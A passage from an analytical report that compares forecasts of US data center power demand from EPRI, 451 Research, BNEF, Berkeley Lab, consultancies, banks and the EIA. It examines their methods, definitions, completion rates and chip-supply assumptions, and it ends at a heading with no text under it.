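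The amount of capacity that opens depends as much on the mix of stages as on the rates. Both pipelines total 100 GW, but the second yields a third less in the medium scenario. A total for announced capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much will open unless it is broken down by stage.

New announcements also raise EPRI's projections by much less than their announced capacity. If developers announced another 50 GW of early-stage projects, the pipeline would grow by half, but the low result would not change, the medium would rise by 5 GW and the high by 15 GW. Even at EPRI's highest rate for early planning, the 101 GW of growth in BNEF's pipeline would add only 30 GW by 2030, less than the roughly 40 GW that BNEF added to its forecast.

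### 451 Research's forecast

451 Research has raised its 2030 forecast by 56% in less than a year.

| Edition | 2025 | 2030 | Change in the 2030 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 58 GW | 117.1 GW | |
| September 2025 | 61.8 GW | 134.4 GW | +15% |
| April 2026 | 64.4 GW | 183.2 GW | +36% |

The June 2025 figure was almost the same as the 118 GW that BNEF forecast 13 months later. 451 Research has also raised its estimates of current demand. In June 2025 it estimated 2024 demand at 47.4 GW, as S&P Global reported, but the growth rate in its April 2026 edition implies about 51.5 GW. Demand in 2025 was 11% above the June forecast. BNEF also underestimated demand for that year, with an error of 16%.

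451 Research's forecast covers the grid power that utilities supply to hyperscale data centers, leased data centers and cryptocurrency mines, including power for cooling and lighting as well as computing. It leaves out data centers that other companies own for their own use and, unlike BNEF's forecast, sites that run entirely on their own power plants. Its list of hyperscale companies is longer than BNEF's because it includes Apple.

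### What 451 Research's gigawatts measure

S&P Global's articles call the gigawatt figures "demand" or "utility power provided", which could mean contracted capacity, installed capacity or actual draw. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives 451 Research's base forecast in energy, as 366 TWh in 2025 and 728 TWh in 2030. Compared with the gigawatt figures in the two 2025 editions, these totals imply utilization of 68% to 72% in 2025 and 62% to 71% in 2030. Utilization would be 100% if the gigawatt figures were average draw, so that meaning can be ruled out.

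The total can't include everything under contract either. The utility American Electric Power (AEP) alone reported 56 GW of contracted load in February 2026, according to Latitude Media, nearly as much as 451 Research's national figure for 2025. The total is therefore either the installed capacity of operating sites or their peak draw. Installed capacity fits EPRI's estimates better. EPRI put IT capacity at 35 to 44 GW in 2024. Adding cooling and other overhead at Berkeley Lab's national average raises that to 51 to 64 GW, and 451 Research's 51.5 GW is near the bottom of that range.

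BNEF's starting point is much lower than 451 Research's, with 47 GW at the end of 2025 compared with 64.4 GW. Neither cryptocurrency mining nor cooling is enough to explain the gap. If BNEF left out mining, the gap should be especially wide in Texas, where mining is the largest source of data center demand in 451 Research's data. But 451 Research's April edition implies about 9.9 GW in Texas in 2025, only 12% more than BNEF's 8.9 GW for the ERCOT grid, while the national gap is 37%. If BNEF's 47 GW covered only computing equipment, adding cooling and other overhead at the national average would bring it to 68 GW, but the same conversion would put BNEF's Texas figure well above 451 Research's.

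The two firms also disagree about current consumption. 451 Research's figure for 2025 is 366 TWh, almost 50% more than the 248 TWh implied by BNEF's figures. It is nearly double EPRI's upper estimate for 2024, which also includes cryptocurrency, and one year's growth can't explain that difference. 451 Research's energy figure may cover more sites than its gigawatt figure, since S&P Global notes that data center energy demand typically includes the company-owned sites that 451 Research leaves out of its gigawatts. If so, the utilization rates above are too high.

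S&P Global has not published an energy equivalent for the 183.2 GW. At 62% to 72% utilization, it would be about 1,000 to 1,150 TWh in 2030, roughly what BNEF's base case implies for 2035. The difference between 118 GW and 183 GW therefore comes partly from different expectations of how fast the industry will grow and partly from different choices about what to count.

451 Research's forecast also requires very fast grid connections. Growth from 64.4 GW to 183.2 GW over five years means utilities would have to supply about 24 GW more each year, whereas BNEF estimates that the annual record is 10 GW. 451 Research's own figures put the increase in 2025 higher, at about 13 GW, but that is still little more than half the necessary pace. Chris Taylor, chief executive of the battery developer GridStor, was skeptical of the forecast even though he had a commercial reason to welcome it. He said in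 S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026), "I'll take the under on the estimate", though he added that even the low end was a shockingly large number.

### The claim that half of 2026 projects face delay or cancellation

In spring 2026, many news outlets reported that about half of the US data centers planned for the year would be delayed or canceled. That claim was broader than the findings of its source, a February report by Sightline Climate, a market intelligence firm. If delays and cancellations on that scale were typical, EPRI's higher completion rates would look unrealistic.

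Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, summarized the report, for which Sightline tracked 777 data centers larger than 50 megawatts, totaling 190 GW, that developers had announced since 2024. Developers planned to open at least 16 GW of this capacity in 2026, across about 140 projects. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no visible progress, even though building usually takes 12 to 18 months. In 2025, 26% of expected capacity was delayed. Wang concluded that it "wouldn't be surprising" if 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 were late.

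This figure was for global capacity unlikely to open before the end of the year, as Sightline Climate (2026) repeated in a March press release. The firm had recorded only nine cancellations, and Latitude Media (2026) reported after an interview with Wang that delays were the norm rather than cancellations.

The meaning of Sightline's estimate changed as news outlets repeated it. On the day of the report, Hiar (2026) wrote in *Data center construction delays grow* that about a third of the year's data centers would be late "or may never be built at all". On April 1, Bloomberg used Sightline's US data in an article about shortages of electrical equipment. Semafor (2026) summarized that article as saying that nearly half of the year's projects were expected to be delayed or canceled. Tom's Hardware (2026) then ran a headline that half of planned US builds "have been" delayed or canceled, although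 its article described a projection for one year. TechSpot (2026) applied Sightline's worldwide figures of 16 GW and 30% to 50% to the US alone.

In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) traced that claim to Bloomberg and Sightline and rejected it. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a competing forecast. Sightline expected about 12 GW to open in the US in 2026, with about 5 GW under construction. SemiAnalysis used satellite images and found more than 5 GW under construction at the sites of the two largest hyperscalers alone. Over six months, its own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for colocation.

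Knuhtsen and colleagues also argue that most of the "delayed" capacity was never likely to open in 2026. One of their examples is a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, whose developer promised only 50 MW in 2026. Some public estimates included all 1.2 GW for that year, so the whole campus would appear late if the first phase slipped.

Other figures support SemiAnalysis's view that Sightline's database is incomplete, although SemiAnalysis has an interest in discrediting a rival. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of openings worldwide in 2025. BNEF's figures imply about 12 GW of growth in the US alone that year, though some of that may be a correction to its earlier count. Sightline's list starts with projects announced in 2024, so it excludes many established sites that were expanding. Its delay rate therefore describes recent,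 publicly announced projects better than it describes the industry as a whole.

### Why delays matter less than cancellations

A one-year delay has little effect on a forecast for 2030. Suppose developers plan to open 14 GW a year, about the pace of BNEF's base case. If 26% of each year's capacity opened a year late, only the late projects from 2030 would be missing at the end of that year, or about 3.6 GW. If half opened a year late, the shortfall would be 7 GW. Canceling 26% of each year's capacity for five years would reduce the total by 18 GW, and canceling half would reduce it by 35 GW. Reports that combine "delayed or canceled" projects into one percentage don't show this difference.

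Longer delays affect these forecasts more. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a large Oracle campus in New Mexico that planned to run on its own gas power. Oracle had trouble meeting air pollution limits with the original turbines, so it switched to fuel cells in April 2026. The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline, but the state had refused in March to let it cross state land, and federal regulators opened a full review of the route in May. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029. The campus could still count toward a 2030 total, though another delay could push it past that year.

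### Which completion rates are realistic

The evidence is strongest for projects already under construction, and EPRI's assumption that all or most of them will be running by 2030 is reasonable. *Data Center Flexibility* (2026), by the consulting firm Teneo, studied about 30 delayed or canceled projects and found that trouble was unlikely once a developer had its permits. Failures often came earlier, when developers misjudged local concerns. The sample can't give an overall failure rate because it includes only troubled projects, but the finding agrees with BNEF's that risk has historically fallen once construction begins. Construction schedules often slip, but usually by months. SemiAnalysis estimates that the first 50 megawatts at a Nebius data center in New Jersey took 10 or 11 months instead of the promised four.

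The rate for advanced planning is the most important and the hardest to check. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past the riskiest phase when it has at least two of the following: land, a defined power source and approved permits. Developers seldom publish enough to show whether a project meets that test. Even a contract with a utility can be weak. Of AEP's 56 GW, 36 GW was in ERCOT's territory, where customers had signed letters of intent instead of full service agreements. Broader counts are no more precise. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) quotes the writer Edward Zitron, who cited data from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie showing that only 33% of 241 GW of disclosed capacity was under active development. If all of that 33% opened and nothing else did, the overall completion rate would fall between the low and medium results for the first invented pipeline.

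Early-stage projects are the least likely to open by 2030. At BNEF's average speeds, a project just starting when EPRI published its scenarios would open after 2030 even if a hyperscaler built it. EPRI's medium rate of 10% allows for some unusually fast developers. Its high rate of 30% would require many of them, but BNEF found that about half of the largest proposals come from companies that have never completed a data center.

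Many early-stage projects are also duplicates or speculative. Developers often announce several projects at once to see which gets permits and power first, according to Latitude Media. S&P Global reported that in 2025 AEP had requests for 190 GW of new demand but customer commitments for only 24 GW by 2030, or 13%. The gap shows how much easier it is to request power than to commit to it, though a utility's queue differs from a list of announced projects.

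Local opposition mostly affects this stage. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, estimates that opponents blocked or delayed at least $156 billion of projects in 2025. Because that total includes delayed projects, it can't be converted into a completion rate. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss moratoria as a threat to 2026 openings. The four Indiana counties they name had no data centers when they adopted bans, and developers had planned less than 5 megawatts in Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban. They wrote in June, before New York enacted its moratorium. A ban on new permits would mainly affect projects due several years later, so their argument is sound for 2026 but of little use for forecasting 2030.

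Opposition has not stopped new proposals. Munis (2026) reported in *Fortune* that developers added 25 GW to the US pipeline in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter. Munis presented the drop as a sign of a slowdown. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals of more than 100 MW worldwide in the first half of 2026 and described the planned capacity as still at historic levels. Under EPRI's rates, most of these proposals would add little by 2030 unless their developers had secured power and permits before announcing them.

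## Forecasts from chips, servers and computing demand

A forecaster can avoid assuming completion rates by estimating power demand from computers rather than buildings. Market research firms track sales of chips and servers, and manufacturers publish each machine's maximum power. Berkeley Lab bases its national estimates on this method, and BNEF used a version of it for its AI chip scenario. The method still requires assumptions about how many machines companies will buy, how long they will keep them and how heavily they will use them.

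### How equipment sales become electricity use

The calculation starts with annual shipments. The forecaster adds each year's shipments to the machines already in service and subtracts those that have reached the end of their working life. Multiplying the remaining number by the average power draw and the hours in a year gives the machines' consumption. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) then adds cooling and electrical losses:

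TWh per year = servers in use × average draw in kW × 8,760 × PUE ÷ 1 billion

Suppose manufacturers ship one million servers a year, each server lasts five years and each draws 2 kW on average. The five million servers in use would consume 87.6 TWh a year, or 99.5 TWh at a PUE of 1.136. If each server lasted only four years, the total at that PUE would fall to 79.6 TWh.

Smith and colleagues apply this calculation separately to ordinary servers and several kinds of AI server, then add storage and networking equipment. AI servers contain accelerators, chips designed to do many calculations at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), sold mainly by Nvidia. The rest are custom chips that companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon design for their own use. The laboratory's main inputs are as follows.

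| Input | 2024 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers of all kinds shipped | 5.9 million | 10.6 million |
| AI accelerators shipped | just over 7 million | 19 million |
| AI servers in use | 4.2 million | nearly 19 million |
| Training's share of AI server power | 35% | 20% |
| PUE of facilities serving AI equipment | 1.145 | 1.136 |
| National average PUE | 1.45 | 1.36 |

The shipment figures come from the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC). The laboratory assumes that AI servers last five years on average and other servers 5.7 years. It takes the rated power of Nvidia machines from published specifications and that of most other machines from Omdia, another research firm.

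IDC's forecasts are least certain for the later years, because customers place orders only six months to two years ahead. Custom chips are especially hard to count, since their owners rarely disclose how many they install. IDC uses its worldwide total for custom chips as its US figure, although some of Google's run in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the Netherlands. The laboratory lacked the data to correct this, so its main estimate probably includes some chips that run abroad.

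The laboratory's utilization rates for training and inference average 32% in 2030, when training takes only 20% of AI server power. This average measures how busy the processors are rather than how much of a building's installed capacity is in use, but it conflicts with BNEF's view that AI work uses capacity more fully. That view is more convincing for training than for inference.

### Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2030

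In the laboratory's main scenario, the Reference Case, data centers use 649 TWh in 2030, up from 192 TWh in 2024. Smith and colleagues project that AI servers will use 55% of the 2030 total and 84% of the electricity used by all servers. Those percentages and the average PUE give an approximate breakdown of the 2030 total.

| Use of electricity in 2030 | TWh | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 357 | 55% |
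| Other servers | 68 | 10% |
| Storage and networking | 52 | 8% |
| Cooling and electrical losses | 172 | 26% |

The AI servers' 357 TWh works out to an average of a little over 2 kW per server, which agrees with the laboratory's figure for servers with four GPUs, the most common kind by then.

The cooling estimate is harder to reconcile with the other inputs. If every AI server were in a facility with a PUE of 1.136, all the remaining equipment would need a PUE of about 2.0 to bring the national average to 1.36. The national average was already 1.55 in 2018. Many AI servers in the model are therefore presumably in less efficient buildings. If they were all in facilities with a PUE of 1.136 and everything else had a PUE of 1.55, the total would be about 590 TWh, or 9% lower.

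The laboratory calculates that 649 TWh would be 11.8% of US electricity in 2030. That percentage relies on a national forecast that implies 24% growth in consumption outside data centers over six years. Without that growth, 649 TWh would be 14.3% of the total. BNEF's share for 2030 is also about 12%, but if BNEF expects slower growth outside data centers, the similarity would be a coincidence.

Four other scenarios each change one part of the model, and a further pair combines the lowest and highest values.

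| Scenario | What changes | TWh in 2030 | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference Case | | 649 | 11.8% |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer accelerators | 578 | 10.5% |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | AI servers last four years | 590 | 10.7% |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom chips | 664 | 12.1% |
| High Inference Energy | Inference servers are busier, and idle AI servers draw more | 782 | 14.2% |
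| Combined low | All the low values | 521 | 9.5% |
| Combined high | All the high values | 843 | 15.3% |

The range of 9.5% to 15.3% is a stress test rather than a probability estimate. Its ends assume that every input is at its extreme at once, which Smith and colleagues consider unlikely. Actual consumption could still fall outside the range, because none of the scenarios allows for a shortage of grid power, a change in regulation or a technological breakthrough.

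Data centers in the Reference Case would need 148 GW of interconnection capacity at the laboratory's assumed utilization of 50%. The High Inference Energy case has the largest effect on electricity use of any single change, but data centers would need no more capacity because their utilization would rise to about 60%.

The laboratory's assumption of 50% utilization accounts for much of the difference between its 148 GW and the 118 GW in BNEF's base case. At 63% utilization, close to the rate BNEF's figures imply for 2025, data centers with 118 GW of capacity could use the same 649 TWh a year as the laboratory's 148 GW. The energy figures are closer than the capacity figures, since BNEF's base case works out to 540 to 620 TWh.

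### Changes since the December 2024 report

The laboratory's previous report projected that data centers would use 6.7% to 12.0% of US electricity in 2028. The new range of 9.5% to 15.3% is for 2030, so much of the increase comes from two more years of growth. For 2028, the new Reference Case is 464 TWh, near the middle of the old range of 325 to 580 TWh.

That stability came despite large changes in the inputs. Smith and colleagues added custom chips, which the earlier report had left out, and newer GPUs that draw more power. They also raised total server shipments in 2028 by 20%. In the other direction, they replaced the 40% inference utilization rate with one that reaches only 20% by 2030, after industry experts told them the old figure was too high. They also shortened the working life of AI servers from 5.7 years to 5.

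IDC cut its forecast of accelerators shipped in 2030 by as much as half but substantially raised its forecast of sales revenue. Buyers are moving to fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips. IDC now counts future high-end GPUs in equivalents of one Nvidia model, the B300, so a chip with more silicon than a B300 counts as more than one unit. A forecaster can therefore infer little about electricity use from a drop in the number of chips without also knowing how much power each one draws.

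Smith and colleagues compare the laboratory's projection of 649 TWh in 2030 with an early 2025 projection by the International Energy Agency, which used a broadly consistent approach but arrived at about 430 TWh. The laboratory's figure is 51% higher, which they attribute to different expectations about shipments.

### BNEF's AI chip scenario

BloombergNEF based its second scenario on an AI chip sales outlook from Bloomberg Intelligence, another Bloomberg research arm. If nothing else limited construction, those sales would support up to 325 GW of new data center capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the US. BloombergNEF puts the US figure 63 GW above its base case in 2033. Utility Dive reports a gap of 42 GW in 2030.

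BNEF discloses much less about this calculation than Berkeley Lab does about its own. Its public summary doesn't give the number of chips, their power, how long they stay in service or the allowance for cooling. The chip sales outlook is available only to Bloomberg's paying clients.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, publishes a simpler version of the same kind of conversion. It multiplies the number of each chip sold by the chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server, networking, cooling and other infrastructure. One million 1 kW chips would therefore need 2.5 GW. Epoch AI's estimates cover chips sold through the end of 2025, so they describe existing rather than future capacity. BNEF's conversion factor could be higher or lower, and a 10% change in it would move BNEF's 207 GW figure by about 21 GW.

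### What the 207 GW measures

Utility Dive describes the 207 GW as total US data center demand in 2033. BNEF's summary describes it as capacity added between 2023 and 2033, and says the scenario covers only AI servers. Tom's Hardware reports BNEF's estimate that the US will have 64% of the world's AI chips in 2033, measured by power demand. That matches the ratio of 207 GW to 325 GW, which supports the narrower description in BNEF's summary.

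Subtracting the 63 GW gap between the scenarios from 207 GW leaves 144 GW for the base case in 2033. If that were total capacity, the base case would add about 9 GW a year from 2030 to 2033 and then 25 GW a year until 2035. BNEF has given no reason for such a jump. Steady growth between its published figures would bring total capacity to about 164 GW in 2033.

If the 144 GW is capacity added since 2023, steady growth implies that the US started with about 20 GW. This seems low, because BNEF's April 2025 report put capacity at almost 35 GW in 2024. The starting figure would be higher if the base case grows faster just after 2030 and more slowly later. The starting point is therefore uncertain, but reading the 144 GW as added capacity fits the published numbers much better than reading it as total capacity.

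Adding the published gaps to the base case gives totals that can be compared with the 207 GW. The 118 GW and 194 GW figures are unsuitable for this comparison because both cover all kinds of data center and apply to different years.

| | 2030 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 118 GW | about 164 GW |
| Gap | 42 GW | 63 GW |
| AI chip scenario, total capacity | at least 160 GW | at least 227 GW |

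These totals are minimums because the chip scenario leaves out growth in non-AI data centers, which the base case includes. BNEF says the real shortfall is therefore larger than 63 GW. For example, if 30 GW of the base case's 144 GW were for non-AI work, the gap for AI alone would be 93 GW.

Some other organizations forecast more capacity than BNEF's chip scenario, which BNEF calls an upper bound. 451 Research expects 183 GW in 2030, compared with at least 160 GW in the chip scenario. 451 Research starts from a higher estimate of current capacity, but it also expects slightly more growth from 2025 to 2030, at 119 GW compared with 113 GW. The chip scenario is best read as the upper limit of BNEF's own analysis.

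ITdaily reports that data centers worldwide would use an additional 1,935 TWh a year by 2033 if AI development continued at its present pace. This is apparently BNEF's estimate of the energy that 325 GW of added capacity would use. It implies 68% utilization, the same rate that BNEF's worldwide figures imply for 2025. At that rate, the 207 GW in the US would use about 1,230 TWh a year, more than all US data centers would use in 2035 under the base case.

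### How the gap could close

BNEF attributes the gap to limits on energy supply and lists four ways it could close:

- Companies replace chips sooner, so that new ones use the space and power of older ones.
- More of the chips go to data centers outside the US.
- Companies buy fewer chips than Bloomberg Intelligence expects.
- Developers build data centers and power supplies at an unprecedented rate.

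Only the last of these would raise actual US construction above the base case. It would require about 22 GW of new capacity a year from 2026 to 2033, compared with about 15 GW in the base case. The record for grid connections is 10 GW a year. BNEF doubts that the credible on-site gas plants announced so far could supply the chip scenario unless grid connections speed up significantly. Another 50 GW of speculative gas projects has no timetable.

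The other three would each have to make a large difference to close the gap alone. The US share of new AI capacity would have to fall from 64% to 44%, or chip purchases for the US would have to be 30% lower than expected. A mixture of smaller changes is more plausible. Companies that can't get power for new sites in Texas or Virginia have a reason to replace old chips in buildings that already have a grid connection, and to build abroad.

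Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh forecast assumes that enough power will be available for all the equipment IDC expects. If the energy limits in BNEF's chip scenario also apply here, some of those machines would replace older ones early, go abroad or remain unsold, and actual consumption would be lower.

### Whether there will be enough chips

A year before BNEF published its scenario, London Economics International argued in *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) that chip supply would fall short of what utilities' forecasts required, which is nearly the opposite of BNEF's conclusion. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental advocacy group, commissioned the study.

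The consultancy first added up forecasts from utilities and grid operators covering about 77% of the US power sector. It used the lowest forecast where there were several, and the total still came to 57 GW of data center growth from 2025 to 2030. It then estimated that each AI chip, with its share of other equipment and cooling, would add about 1.5 kW of demand in 2025 and 1.75 kW in 2030. At those rates, the forecast growth would require an average of 5.8 million chips a year.

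To estimate supply, London Economics International started with the 3.85 million data center GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023. It then applied growth rates forecast for the whole semiconductor industry, which brought production to 7.9 million in 2030. Those chips could support only 63 GW of growth worldwide over the six years. (The figure is unrelated to BNEF's 63 GW gap.) The US would therefore need 90% of the world's new AI chips to meet the utilities' forecasts. The firm considered that unrealistic because the US had less than half the world's data center capacity and Nvidia made 53% of its sales to customers abroad.

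The weak point is the growth rate, which averages 10.7% a year. That was generous for the whole semiconductor industry but far too low for AI chips, a small, fast-growing part of it to which manufacturers can shift production from other products. The consultancy's rates imply about 4.6 million chips worldwide in 2024. The IDC data in Smith and colleagues' report show more than 5 million GPUs shipped to US data centers alone that year, plus nearly 2 million custom chips, a category the consultancy's starting figure left out.

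The difference widens by 2030, when IDC expects shipments of 19 million accelerators. If shipments grow at a steady rate between 2024 and 2030, they will total about 78 million from 2025 to 2030. At the consultancy's own figure for power per chip, that would support about 127 GW of growth, before allowing for chips that replace older ones. The utilities' 57 GW is 45% of that total. The calculation is rough, since custom chips generally use less power than the newest GPUs and some chips will go abroad, but the margin is wide enough to remove the shortage.

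The consultancy's power estimate also matters, though less. It effectively multiplies a chip's rated power by about 2.0 to include everything else in the data center. With Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5, the same chips would support about 78 GW instead of 63 GW, and the US would need 73% of the chips instead of 90%.

Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025) got a milder result from another chip-based comparison in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*. They compared the roughly 90 GW of data center growth in utilities' forecasts with the 65 GW that the investment bank TD Cowen had projected from chip shipments. From this and other market estimates, they concluded that utilities had overstated growth by roughly 25 GW. But TD Cowen made its projection in May 2024, and later forecasts have exceeded it. BNEF's base case now has 71 GW of growth from 2025 to 2030, and its chip scenario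 has at least 113 GW.

By July 2026, BNEF had found that manufacturers were making more than enough chips to meet demand, according to Latitude Media. Chip supply is therefore no longer a good reason to reject utilities' forecasts. The forecasts may still be too high for other reasons, such as duplicate requests for the same data center, which London Economics International also describes. Having enough chips to equip data centers also doesn't mean that companies will build them.

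### Efficiency gains and early retirement

AI chips do more calculations per unit of electricity with each generation. Whether this reduces total consumption depends on how much more computing people use as it becomes cheaper. Smith and colleagues conclude that growth in computing more than cancels the savings, a point that Marshall (2026), in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, quotes. (The headline understates the forecast, since the Reference Case has consumption more than tripling between 2024 and 2030.)

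The historical record supports that conclusion so far, since consumption rose by 14% from 2023 to 2024 despite better chips. But the equipment method can't test whether it will hold in the future, because its formula doesn't include the number of calculations. If more efficient software allowed companies to do the same work with fewer chips, the forecast would change only after market researchers lowered their shipment estimates. Efficiency is therefore one of the main reasons that shipments in 2030 could be lower than expected.

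More efficient chips could also shorten the life of older ones, since a company with limited power can do more work by replacing them. Evidence on chip lifetimes is mixed. Smith and colleagues cite a report from an unnamed Google architect that heavily used GPUs last one to three years, but also Google's statement that its eight-year-old custom chips were still fully in use. One engineer told the laboratory that operators may move older training servers to less demanding work, which would extend their lives.

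In the laboratory's model, reducing the servers' average life from five years to four cuts the number of AI servers in 2030 by about 16%, from nearly 19 million to 16 million. Total electricity use falls by only 9%, partly because the retired servers are the oldest and least powerful.

This result depends on companies buying the same number of chips in both cases. The laboratory reasons that current orders reflect how long buyers expect their chips to last. If chips failed sooner than expected, buyers would probably order replacements, and the number of servers in use might hardly change. Early retirement reduces electricity use only if companies let the number of working machines fall or if the replacements draw less power. Early retirement is a stronger reason to doubt forecasts of new buildings, because replacement chips can often be installed in existing buildings.

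### McKinsey, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs

Consultancies and banks also forecast data center demand, usually by combining expected AI use with financial or construction data. They publish fewer of their assumptions than Berkeley Lab or EPRI do, so their figures are more useful as a guide to the range of expert opinion than as independent evidence.

McKinsey's presentation *The Global Race to Power AI and Manufacturing is Accelerating in 2026* (2026) gives three scenarios for US data centers, all starting from 34 GW in 2025.

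| Scenario | Annual growth | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained roll-out | 19% | 81 GW |
| Continued momentum | 23% | 96 GW |
| Accelerated AI demand | 27% | 114 GW |

Even McKinsey's highest scenario is below BNEF's base case of 118 GW, but the two probably measure different things. McKinsey uses "demand" and "capacity" for the same figures. Its chart of national electricity use shows data centers using about 700 TWh in 2030, which is more than BNEF's base case implies. 96 GW of capacity would have to average about 83% utilization over the year to use that much, so the 96 GW is probably closer to data centers' peak power draw than to their installed capacity. Elsewhere in the presentation, McKinsey adjusts other organizations' forecasts using 6.29 TWh per GW, or 72% utilization, at which 96 GW would use only 604 TWh.

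McKinsey calls its model proprietary. It names AI adoption and the efficiency of software and hardware as the main drivers but doesn't give values for them. For a regional breakdown, which adds up to about the same total for 2030, McKinsey uses project data from S&P Global's 451 Research and assumes that 15% of announced projects (25% in northern Virginia) will not be built, so the forecast is not fully independent of the project lists. The 15% discount is small compared with EPRI's rates, though McKinsey may have already removed the weakest proposals.

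The presentation's figures for 2035 simply extend the middle scenario at two growth rates. Demand reaches 149 GW if growth slows to 9% a year after 2030 and 270 GW if it continues at 23%. McKinsey labels the period highly uncertain.

Bank of America analysts expect data centers to add roughly 125 GW of load over five years, according to Utility Dive. They also estimate that the US could need more than 230 GW of new generating capacity in that time, while regulated utilities are likely to add only about 93 GW. The 125 GW forecast is far above the 71 GW of growth in BNEF's base case and close to 451 Research's 119 GW, although the bank's five-year period starts later.

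Utility Dive's account doesn't explain how the bank made its forecast or whether "load" means contracted capacity, installed capacity or peak draw. The definition matters because data centers drawing a constant 125 GW would use almost 1,100 TWh a year, while 125 GW of installed capacity at 60% utilization would use about 660 TWh.

Goldman Sachs forecasts especially fast near-term growth, with US data center demand rising from 31 GW in 2025 to 41 GW in 2026 and 66 GW in 2027. It puts data centers' share of the national summer peak at 4.1% in 2025 and 8.5% in 2027, and the American Public Power Association reports Goldman's 2026 figure as 5.3%. Dividing the gigawatts by these shares gives a national peak of 756 to 776 GW in all three years, so the gigawatt figures are evidently the power that data centers draw at the summer peak.

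That explains why Goldman's 31 GW for 2025 is far lower than BNEF's 47 GW of installed capacity. If the ratio between them stayed the same, Goldman's 66 GW of peak draw in 2027 would need about 100 GW of installed capacity, three years before BNEF expects 118 GW. The increase of 35 GW in two years is also hard to reconcile with the Energy Information Administration's forecast. At a load factor of 80%, it would add about 245 TWh to annual consumption, but the agency expects consumption by all US customers combined to grow by only about 204 TWh.

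Goldman Sachs' *GS SUSTAIN* (2026), published in March, raised the forecast for growth in data center power demand between 2023 and 2030 to 220%, from 175% the previous December (Goldman Sachs, 2025) and 165% before that. These figures appear to be worldwide. If US data centers' 2023 demand of 176 TWh grew by 220%, it would reach about 563 TWh in 2030, within the range that BNEF's base case implies, but US growth could differ from the global rate.

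The bank's March summary lists six influences on its forecast but doesn't give their weights: how widely people use AI, how productive servers are, electricity prices, government policy, and the availability of parts and workers. The December article adds that AI's share of the data center market would double to 30% in two years. Without server counts or utilization rates, however, outsiders can't tell which assumption changed when the forecast rose from 175% to 220%.

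## Models of the whole energy system: the Energy Information Administration and Rhodium Group

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) and the research firm Rhodium Group include data centers in models that also cover homes, factories, vehicles, fuel supplies and power plants. Forecasts based on projects or chips treat data centers separately from the rest of the economy. The whole-system models can show which power plants would supply additional data centers and how electricity prices would change. They are less useful for predicting how fast data centers will grow, because both organizations set most of that growth before running the model.

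### How EIA models data centers

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026*, released in April, projects US energy use through 2050. The model behind it has separate modules for fuels, power plants and groups of energy users, and data centers belong to the module for commercial buildings. According to EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), that module first projects floor space for 11 types of building in nine regions. It then estimates the cooling, lighting, computing and other services that each square foot needs, and the energy required to provide them.

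This edition of the outlook is the first to treat servers as a separate category. EIA uses its 2018 survey of commercial buildings to estimate how servers are distributed among regions and building types. It estimates how their energy use changes from Berkeley Lab's December 2024 figures for the number of servers and the power each one draws. The outlook predates the laboratory's 2026 update. In the outlook's foreword, EIA says it has launched new surveys, but the server projections still rely on the 2018 one.

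The model covers server rooms in offices, hospitals and other buildings as well as standalone data centers. In the case with the fastest data center growth, EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) projects that servers would use 818 TWh in 2050, with 581 TWh in standalone data centers and 237 TWh in server rooms in other buildings. The amount for server rooms is more than the 192 TWh Berkeley Lab estimates for all US data centers in 2024, which is surprising because most new capacity is on large dedicated sites. The 2018 survey may be leading the model to assign too much of the growth to other buildings.

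EIA assumes that servers draw almost the same power at every hour of the day. This assumption is about the daily pattern of their power use, not how much of their capacity is used. The server totals exclude cooling, ventilation and other computing equipment. The model calculates cooling separately and assumes that floor space with servers needs almost three times as much cooling as other floor space.

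### The baseline and the high-demand case

EIA's outlook has 11 cases, each with different assumptions. The two that matter most for data centers are the Counterfactual Baseline, which keeps the laws and regulations of December 2025, and the High Electricity Demand case, which changes the assumptions about servers.

| In 2050, unless stated | Counterfactual Baseline | High Electricity Demand |
|---|---|---|
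| Servers in use | 60 million | 113 million |
| AI servers' share of all servers | about 30% | about 60% |
| Growth in the number of AI servers after 2040 | linear | exponential |
| Extra efficiency gains after 2040 | 10% less power every three years | none |
| Average power of AI servers | | 40% higher than in the baseline |
| Electricity used by servers | 446 TWh | 818 TWh |

The 10% reductions in the baseline come on top of historical improvements in efficiency, and they compound, so three of them by 2050 would lower average power by 27%. Without these reductions, servers would use about 610 TWh in the baseline, so this assumption accounts for nearly half the difference between the cases.

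In both cases, the number of AI servers grows exponentially until at least 2040. The high case therefore mainly shows the effect of rapid growth continuing after 2040, and is not designed to test construction in the early 2030s as fast as BNEF forecasts.

### Conflicting figures for 2050

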